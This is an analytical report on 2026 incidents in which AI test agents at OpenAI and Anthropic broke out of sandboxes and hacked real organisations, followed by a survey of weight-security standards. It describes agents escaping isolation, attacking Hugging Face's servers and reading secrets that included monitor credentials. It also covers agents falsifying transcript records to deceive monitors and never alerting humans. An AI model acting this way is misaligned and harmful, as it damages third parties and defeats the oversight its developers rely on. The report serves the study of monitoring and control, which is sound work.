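OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, the flag. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.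 The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board, and some had far larger budgets than OpenAI's customers can get.

An agent's persistence depends largely on its training and budget. The developer controls both and can reduce them, but the agent would then get less work done.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags. But they had also read the paper describing the test and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's grader did not check how flags were obtained, so persisting with the attack could not improve their scores.

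OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' aim was incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that they were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents' chains of thought referred more often to learning how the grader worked than to getting the solutions. An automated analysis of 100 agents identified learning about the grader as the main aim of about 60, although the investigators did not check the results in detail. A monitor that looks for prohibited actions doesn't depend on the developer identifying the aim correctly.

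### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They found flaws in this server, used it to reach the internet, and left messages for each other on the server. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking by customers to measure the models' full ability.

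Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% ran on the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

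| Date in 2026 | What there was to see | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | No response on record |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then its responders | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and the board, and advised that the test need not stop |
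| 4–5 July | A server outage, then signs of an intruder with administrator rights | OpenAI's monitoring systems, then its responders | Took the server offline, fixed known flaws and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents back on the internet, with a new board | Nobody, as far as the record shows | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Locked the agents out |
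| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, among others | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Investigated, and began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's responders | Contacted Hugging Face, identified its own agents and began containment |

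OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. Nine days is less than the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's cases, but the agents had first reached the internet through the server on 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI identified them.

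Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its response was only part of the reason the attack ended. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs unexpectedly.

OpenAI's discovery was also partly luck. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

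### Four failures between signal and action

Monitoring can fail because there is no signal, nobody reads the signal, the person who reads it doesn't tell the decision-makers, or the decision-makers don't act. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, more sensors don't help a company whose staff ignore alarms, and a faster alarm doesn't help if nobody has the authority to stop a test.

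There is clear evidence that OpenAI lacked signals. It used automated monitors to read agents' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors did not run on the tests involved in the incident, so in Anderson's terms, the monitoring did not cover every access. The technical report lists no alert between 8 and 18 July, although agents openly discussed their plans for most of that time.

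There is less evidence that staff left an alert unread. Responders investigated all three alerts that OpenAI describes. The transcripts contained plenty of evidence that went unread at the time, but OpenAI had not assigned any person or program to read them, so this was mainly a gap in coverage.

The clearest failure to escalate came in late May, when a team saw both the message board and the internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant, even though the 27 June responders had also identified the board.

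The decision on 27 June comes closest to escalation without action. An alarm had reached the people on call, they understood roughly what was happening, and they let the test continue. Their decision is easier to understand because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about hacking doesn't show whether the agents have gone beyond the task. Responders need a clear rule, such as stopping the run after any contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated.

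OpenAI acted on 5 July, but its diagnosis was incomplete. It treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and repaired the flaws it knew about. Rebuilding the server also erased the board as a side effect. The agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. Stopping the June run might not have prevented this either, because the research model had learned to use such boards during training, and later tests would have used the same model.

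OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on these missed chances. The technical report says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, while the shorter account says they should have.

### Would the safeguards on products have caught it?

OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It bases this claim on tests of several safeguards, which it ran in different ways after the incident.

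The classifiers that block hacking requests would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym. But the test requires attacks, so this doesn't show that the classifiers can distinguish the hacking OpenAI had assigned from hacking it had not. The classifiers also can't stay on during a test of a model's full hacking ability, because they would block the work being measured.

OpenAI also repeated the test with the scaffold and standing instructions from its products, which tell an agent to stay within its task. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is evidence that the agents would have misbehaved less often, but not that a monitor would have caught them. Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small when tens of thousands of agents are running. It would leave 12 of the 1,200 agents on the board, and it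 took only one to start the board, though 12 agents might never have found each other.

A third safeguard, auto-review, is closer to monitoring. Before a tool call that needs extra permissions runs, a second model checks it and blocks it if it is risky or asks the user. OpenAI applied auto-review to transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one tested. The company doesn't report the number of transcripts or the false-positive rate. A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. These agents responded to most obstacles by looking for another route, so some would probably have tried again.

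OpenAI's strongest claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, during its investigation, OpenAI had improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. If the system in this comparison included those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the security team had already received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

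No outsider has confirmed these results. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The tests make it plausible that the products are considerably safer than the research setup, but they don't establish that the safeguards would have stopped a group of agents that kept looking for ways around them.

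### Agents that falsify the evidence

A monitor that reads transcripts depends on their accuracy, and many of these agents worked on falsifying them. Wijk and colleagues found false records of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. For example, a transcript might show one command when the agent had run another. The cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

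OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 7%, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that the investigators read. OpenAI may have meant other records or earlier training runs. Until that is clear, it is safer to assume that an agent with enough control of its sandbox can falsify part of its own record. Staff could check that record against a log of commands kept outside the sandbox.

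The agents did not try to conceal their chains of thought, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read them. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but very rarely about how to hide from people. This helps monitors that read the reasoning, at least for these models. The benefit would disappear if agents began to treat their reasoning as evidence to conceal.

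Staff also can't rely on one agent to report another. In their search, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. A few agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, but they recorded their objections only in their notes or on the board.

The agents also read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud on 19 July, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool. These credentials were part of the monitor's trusted computing base. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them.

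Finding out what had happened was also difficult. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of the material. This used about $400,000 in API credits over six days. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no case of it lying, but could not rule that out.

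### Anthropic's test breaches and the Medicare case

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that the incidents involved six runs and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unidentified research model.

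Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If staff had read a random 1% of the runs, their chance of seeing any of the six would have been about 6%. An automated search for connections to outside addresses would have been much more likely to find them, because no run was supposed to make such a connection.

Unlike the agents at OpenAI, Claude did not have to break out of its sandbox. Irregular, an outside testing company, operated the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for leaving the environment connected to the internet. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) explains that each model was given a hacking exercise and told it was in a simulation with no internet access. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of persistence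 than OpenAI's, but stronger evidence that a developer should check a sandbox from outside before trusting it.

They are also the clearest example of unread evidence, which sat in stored transcripts for about three months. The State of AI reports that, according to Anthropic, two of the three victim organisations had not noticed the intrusion either.

A case involving an online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, also came to light late. It happened in June 2026, but the developer learned of it only in August.

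The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures also can't show how common such breaches are at other developers, since Anthropic found its own only by looking for them. A developer that has never searched its old test runs has little basis for saying it has had none.

### What the incidents say about deployed products

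Several conditions made these incidents more likely than similar behaviour would be in a commercial product. OpenAI had removed safeguards, given some agents unusually large budgets and set tasks that may have had no solution. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype. In Anthropic's tests, the isolation was faulty from the start. The share of agents that misbehaved is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often customers' agents would do so.

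But some of these conditions also occur in ordinary use. Customers unknowingly give agents impossible tasks, for example when a file is missing or a password has expired. The message board began this way, when an agent in a training run asked others for a file it couldn't reach. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, though without the classifiers that customers' requests pass through. OpenAI recommends auto-review to its customers, but they may not all use it.

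The incidents are most relevant to developers' internal use of their models, where strong models often run before testing is finished. A company has to remove some safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability accurately, so it needs its most reliable isolation and monitoring for those tests. In these cases, both were weaker than on the products.

### Reforms after July 2026

OpenAI's accounts of 26 August announce changes that address each of the four failures:

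| Change | Status on 26 August 2026 | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chains of thought in all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required, with the rollout still under way | No signal |
| Notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming up | A goal | Signal not read |
| Rules on which behaviour to escalate and which teams must respond | In development | Signal not escalated |
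| Pausing the activity if responders to a severe alert can't show within 30 minutes that it is false | Expected of responders | Escalation without action |
| Ending a test automatically if nobody responds | In development | Escalation without action |

OpenAI also requires this monitoring whenever its Astra-class models, which may be capable of the most serious attacks, use tools. It was separating research systems more strictly from the internet and each other, and adding decoys and automated tests to check that its controls work. Some research was slowly resuming under the new rules, while other work had to wait for upgrades.

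In June the responders were unsure, and they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new pause rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to keep the test running.

The times in OpenAI's report allow a rough check of whether 30 minutes is fast enough. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. If it had taken half an hour to notify staff and another half hour for them to decide, they would have paused the tests at about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets.

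On 11 July, one of the agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face at 04:38, and they were on the message board within 26 minutes. Monitoring with a one-hour delay would have been too late to keep the credentials from the other agents, but early enough to prevent most of the damage, because no agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. Anthropic's real-time classifier avoids this delay for the escape attempts it recognises.

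Both estimates assume that the monitor raises an alarm at once and that severe alerts are rare. If OpenAI's monitors produced 100 false severe alerts a day and each took half an hour to rule out, the company would need about two people on duty at all times to check them. Under that pressure, responders might dismiss alerts too quickly, or pause so much research that managers relax the rule. The August accounts don't include a false-positive rate or how often staff meet the 30-minute goal.

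A pause also works only if the developer knows where its model is running. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all work involving the research model's family had been shut down. It then found another version still in use, and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools that can find and stop tests across the company.

The reforms depend heavily on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. OpenAI has found that monitors relying on these notes are weaker on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, so the logs and network controls outside the model need to work even when its notes reveal nothing. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now also rewards its models during training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. An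 agent that gives up on an impossible task has less reason to attack anything, but the developer still needs independent monitoring to find out whether the training has worked.

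## Protection against states: what it would take and what developers claim

The network controls that would contain a runaway agent also hinder a foreign intelligence service. But such a service can bribe a technician, tamper with equipment before delivery, and keep trying for years. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, its highest level of protection. A group of engineers has since drafted a design for SL5.

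### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, data-centre operators, chip makers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head of security at Anthropic contributed, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves ordinary security to existing American government standards.

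The draft is mainly for a company that has almost automated its own AI research. Such a company may earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it can afford to keep the model on a network that no customer can reach. The design has seven main parts:

| Part | Requirement | Attacks it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | No connection to any outside network | Theft over the internet, use with stolen keys or false accounts, remote tampering |
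| Weight enclaves | Only tested and signed programs run where the weights are | Theft of the weights, changes to the model |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardware restricts how much can leave an enclave | Theft by an intruder or an AI agent that nobody has noticed |
| Shielded buildings | Guarded entrances, no wireless devices, blocked radio signals | Eavesdropping, physical tampering with chips and monitors |
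| Vetting and two-person access | Nobody enters alone or handles the weights alone | Theft, misuse and tampering by insiders |
| Chips that don't trust their host | The server can't read the chip's protected memory | Theft or alteration by someone who controls the server |
| Screening of outside data | New data waits in a separate area until it passes checks | Poisoned training data, hostile prompts |

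#### The network and the enclaves

A weight enclave is a separate part of the isolated network, much larger than the secure enclaves inside a processor. It contains every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training and inference. Nobody may write and run code there interactively, and engineers have to test and sign each program before it enters.

The rest of the network has looser rules because researchers and AI agents need to try things quickly. Agents run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. An agent that broke out, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would have no route to the internet and would still have to get into an enclave to reach its own weights. It might, however, damage other systems on the research network. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specifically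 for them.

Each enclave has to fit in one building. The company can connect its buildings, but every link between them must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The enclaves themselves may not connect to each other over the network. To move more data than an enclave's outgoing limit allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives.

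The limit on outgoing data is the last defence against theft, and because hardware enforces it, it should hold even if an intruder controls the software. It works only if the weights are far larger than the useful output. The draft suggests saving capacity by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing the chain of thought from an answer before it leaves. Some monitors need the chain of thought, so the company would have to run them inside the enclave, where every update needs testing and signing. That would make the monitors harder for an intruder to alter, but staff would also take longer to adapt them to a new kind of attack.

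#### Buildings and people

All equipment on the network has to be in rooms built to the US government's standard for handling secret intelligence. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in. Phones, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The enclosures around the enclave's servers must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced model might also learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions, and the same shielding would block these messages.

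The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the person and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must also approve any operation on the weights, at least one of them from the highest level.

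#### Chips that do not trust their host

An AI chip usually gets its work from a host, the server's main processor and operating system, which may be able to read the chip's memory. Someone who takes over the host could therefore copy the weights. The draft requires the chip to control access to its own memory. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before they reach the host. The chip also refuses to run unsigned code and uses attestation to prove what it is running.

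Today's chips do not fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure enclave in the host's processor to isolate their memory, and the manufacturers' security promises exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail showed how someone with access to the hardware could exploit that dependence.

Even with signed code, an intruder who controls the host might run approved operations in an unexpected order, so that together they leak data that none of them would leak alone. To prevent this, the chip could refuse any order that engineers have not approved, or engineers could combine many small operations into a few large programs and check each program for leaks. AI companies have to request such features while chip makers are still designing the chips, because the features can't be added afterwards.

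#### The aim and the open questions

The task force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, and wants any company that decides to use it to be able to activate it within six months. No company has to use it. Six months is about as long as a new model's lead over open models in hacking, which AISI put at four to seven months. A company that waited to discover a dangerous ability before activating SL5 might have weaker protection for most of that lead. To avoid that, it would have to decide before it trained the model.

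Thiergart and colleagues name three open questions that could change the design:

- **Vetting.** A private employer can't search intelligence files and has limited powers to investigate applicants. The authors do not know whether private vetting can be good enough, or whether companies will need the government's help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff.
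- **Hostile data.** The authors concede that the best available screening methods fail against sophisticated attackers and that solving this will take research breakthroughs.
- **Links between buildings.** Even several encryption devices in a row may not protect a long-distance connection from a state. If large transfers have to travel on drives, training one model across several sites may become impossible. The authors speculate that reinforcement learning might work if couriers synchronised the sites once a day.

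They also have not settled how tight the limits on outgoing data should be, whether suitable chips will be ready in time, or who should certify a building. In this version the company's own security chief certifies it, and they ask whether that gives any real assurance compared with a government inspection.

### A service that has to stay connected

A chatbot with millions of users can't run on a network with no outside connection, and the draft assumes that the public can't reach any part of the network. A company that wants SL5 protection therefore has to keep its most dangerous models for internal use and sell weaker ones.

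This works only if the two kinds of model have different weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is available by invitation only. Fable 5 has broader classifiers that block dangerous requests. Restricting Mythos 5 limits who may use the model without those classifiers, but it does not make the weights more secure, because a thief who copied Fable 5 from a public server would also have Mythos 5.

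A public service can still adopt much of the SL5 design. It can run its models in shielded buildings with vetted staff and allow only signed programs near the weights. Users need to receive only text, so a gateway can block everything else. The service can't set a very low limit on outgoing data, but it can slow theft by checking that each answer came from the model.

Incoming prompts are harder to control. The draft includes prompts in the data that must be screened, and people have to review at least a sample of what the software flags. This may be practical for a delivery of training data, but users expect an answer within seconds. Even with a low false-positive rate, a large service would flag more harmless prompts than people could review in that time. In practice, the service would reject suspicious prompts automatically, as today's classifiers do, and accept that some attacks get through.

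The weights also have to be readable somewhere while the model is answering. In a white paper on confidential inference, Anthropic outlines a service that runs the model inside a trusted execution environment to protect both the customer's data and the weights. The AI chip may have its own protected mode, or engineers can connect an ordinary chip to a secure enclave on the main processor. The second arrangement works with more kinds of chip, but its security also depends on that connection. In either case, the operator's staff can run the service without being able to read the weights, as long as the hardware protections hold.

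These measures could make theft much slower and riskier, but RAND's minimum list for SL5 includes complete isolation of the stored weights. A company can't easily isolate the weights completely while running copies on servers that handle public requests.

Better protection of the weights also does nothing about unauthorised use through the API. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes what appears to be the Mythos Preview case of April 2026, with details missing from the press accounts. Contractors at data-labelling suppliers used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had touched the weights, so the measures that protect them would not have detected the access.

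### Can anyone keep a state out?

Some specialists think that protecting weights from states is mostly a matter of money and time. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, made this case in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He argued that such protection requires no new fundamental science, because experts already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware. Modern phones, for example, have a separate security chip that stays protected when someone breaks into the rest of the phone. Engineers could develop similar chips to guard model weights.

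Ladish did not think companies would do this without help. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and noted that RAND expected some of the research to take up to five years. A company that paid this much would fall behind competitors that did not. He therefore wanted the government to help with money, staff vetting and armed guards. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written by some of the researchers behind the RAND scale, also proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

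Other people with experience in security think that nobody can protect a file in daily use against a top-priority state operation for years. Encryption can protect a file that nobody opens, but running a model requires constant access to its weights, so some chips, programs and staff must be able to reach them. The attacker can spend years looking for one mistake in any of these. Even perfectly enforced security rules could fail, because the people who wrote them may have overlooked a method that spies use. Some of the experts RAND consulted were similarly pessimistic about stopping such operations.

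The pessimists also doubt that companies would adopt the full design. Isolation and strict control of suppliers make daily work harder, and organisations often replace such measures with weaker ones and treat them as equivalent. Ladish's worry about incentives supports this doubt, although he thinks government involvement could solve the problem.

Past thefts give the pessimists some support. Ladish himself mentioned the F-35 fighter, whose designs China stole by breaking into less secure contractors and using that access to reach other systems. Chinese hackers also took 22 million personnel records from the US government. In both cases the owner had strong reasons to protect the data and plenty of money. But these thefts involved systems that outsiders could reach over a network, and contractors held some of the data. They are weak evidence about a single shielded building with no outside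 connection, though they suggest that an attacker would probably start with its suppliers.

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what protection means. Suppose a network that meets SL5 has an 85% chance of resisting a top-priority operation for two years. If the odds are the same in each two-year period, it has about a 61% chance of resisting for six years. If four companies have similar models and equally secure networks, and a state attacks all of them independently, the state has a 48% chance of getting into at least one within two years. A pessimist who expects some state to steal a leading model eventually could therefore be right even if every network performs as SL5 requires.

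Two years of protection may still be enough for a particular model, because newer models will probably have overtaken it by then, but the same network would have to protect those newer models too. A model that can speed up AI research is a harder case, since a thief could use it to build a successor long before the original became obsolete.

The claim that no new science is necessary is more convincing for preventing theft than for preventing tampering with a model. Against theft, the draft relies on limits, encryption and chips, which engineers already know how to build in some form. Defending against poisoned data, according to the draft, requires breakthroughs. RAND describes avoiding significant security gaps as "highly challenging" even with a broad set of measures. Building a small enclave to the full standard and letting a government team try to break in would provide better evidence.

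### What developers claim today

Anthropic has been the most specific about which attackers it tries to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list from Anthropic's policy at the time, which included activist and criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees. The policy also covered state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", but not a state that developed a new method to break into Anthropic in particular. Descriptions of Anthropic's claim as limited to non-state attackers were therefore slightly too narrow.

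The policy also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who had lasting access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. These are the employees with the best opportunity to steal a model. The policy treated data-centre companies' staff as part of the supply chain, not as insiders.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes nearly the same scope as before. The company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such attackers. These protections roughly match SL3 on RAND's scale, except that SL3 also covers insiders, whom RAND puts in the same grade as crime syndicates.

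Some of Anthropic's other risk documents do not address human attackers. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, covers only harm that results largely from the model's own actions. A low risk rating in such a document is not evidence that the weights are safe from a state. Hacking is also not among the four threats that Anthropic's policy rates, although concerns about it led to many of the changes in the August report. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" mainly because of one series of hacking incidents, though it acknowledged that its formal argument probably still supported the lower rating.

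The August report lists ten measures that protect the weights. Four of them have close counterparts in the SL5 draft:

| Anthropic's measure | SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Limits that hardware enforces at the edge of an enclave |
| Two people approve access to the weights | The same, with at least one person vetted at the highest level |
| Only approved programs may run | Only tested and signed programs may run, and the chip checks the signature |
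| Separate network segments | No connection to any outside network |

The remaining six cover logins, approved devices and locations, cloud storage and central monitoring. One requires staff with special cloud permissions to log in again every hour. The list includes nothing like the draft's shielded buildings or chips that lock out their host. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten measures but removed the caveats from the public version without identifying the six, so outsiders don't know which measures are weaker than they seem.

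Anthropic expects the task to get harder. It keeps adding data centres from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and attackers are gaining better AI tools faster than defenders can improve their systems. As the company gets better at stopping misuse, by checking customers more strictly and making distillation less useful, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive to attackers with the skill to do it.

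Other developers state their aims differently, which makes comparison difficult. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels and recommended protection that rises with a model's abilities, from roughly SL2 for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models and do not describe the company's present security. In its 2025 framework, xAI claimed that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its models, which is close to Anthropic's position.

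OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed the kinds of controls that a highly capable model needs, including regular audits by outsiders, but did not specify which attackers these controls would stop. In its framework of the same year, Meta promised to prevent theft of the most dangerous models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording allows Meta to stop where protection becomes too expensive, which is where Ladish thought companies would fall short. No developer claimed in these frameworks that it could withstand a top-priority state operation.

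### Who can check

A company can support a security claim with a promise, an audit or an adversarial test. In a promise, the company tells outsiders what it intends to do. In an audit, someone else compares the company's records and practices with a standard. In an adversarial test, skilled people try to break in and report how far they got.

#### Promises

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it. Companies that sign must set a security goal naming the attackers their protections should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The goal therefore has to cover states only if the company expects them to attack. Anthropic could hardly argue that no state is interested, because it has publicly described state-backed groups misusing its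 models. METR (2025) has published an example framework based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blanks for companies to fill in.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They must also report serious safety incidents to California, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign state could steal a company's best model without the company having to report it under this rule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and report incidents. Neither law requires companies to let outsiders test their defences.

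Published frameworks also leave out who has to act. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a typical developer's public documents together with the relevant laws and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents named someone with the authority to expand a model's use, but did not identify who could pause or restrict the model, or who was responsible for reporting incidents. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't check.

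In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to publish a safety framework, test results and a risk report at least every six months. It also acknowledged that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI.

#### Audits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules for choosing external reviewers and for what they may see, which can be more than the public sees. For its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to show some reviewers the passages it had removed and ask whether it was right to remove them. A similar arrangement could let a reviewer see the hidden caveats about weight security.

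Outside reviewers do sometimes publish findings that disagree with the company's. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review. But METR was assessing an argument about research automation, so its finding is not evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

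An auditor can confirm that two people approve each access to the weights, or that the company keeps its logs for as long as required. But auditors work from a list of requirements, and a state may use a method that is not on the list. The SL5 draft shows how this can happen, since it still leaves open whether its requirements for vetting and long-distance links are strong enough.

#### Adversarial tests

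A few outsiders have tested a developer's defences from inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a METR employee who spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring pipeline. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. An auditor working from a checklist would probably have missed the vulnerabilities, because nobody knew about them yet. An evaluator embedded in the company for longer could also check whether the fixes hold and whether new systems introduce new flaws.

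One person working for three weeks is a weak substitute for a state. An operation of RAND's top grade, with 1,000 people working for two years, would involve more than 30,000 times as much labour. A commercial tester also has to obey the law. As Ladish pointed out, states can plant spies in the company, threaten staff and break into suppliers that the company doesn't own. He concluded that only a government has attackers good enough to tell a company whether it has reached SL5. Anderson's objection to test teams applies even to a government team, because a better team might still get in.

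#### Four ways to organise the checking

RAND has also studied how to make companies follow security rules. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues examined seven American compliance systems, including some from the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They found that such systems work less well when any of four elements is weak: a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties or rewards. They then compared four approaches for AI:

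| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and nobody has tried any of the four approaches on AI companies in this form. Only the government standards would explicitly aim to stop states. They would also combine all three kinds of evidence: developers would submit security plans, officials would inspect them, and government teams would try to break in. Certification by industry or authorisation for federal sales would rely mostly on outside audits and regular scans for known flaws. Mitch and colleagues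 warn that strict rules for everyone could slow innovation and keep small firms out of the market, so they recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and resources.

Most of the SL5 Task Force's unanswered questions about vetting and testing concern things only governments can do. Under the voluntary approach, the government could provide some of this help without a new law, by offering its penetration tests and staff vetting to AI developers that ask for them. A developer that did so would have to show the state its weakest points. The agencies with the best attackers also collect unreported flaws for their own operations, so the agreement would need to require them to tell the developer about every way in that they find.
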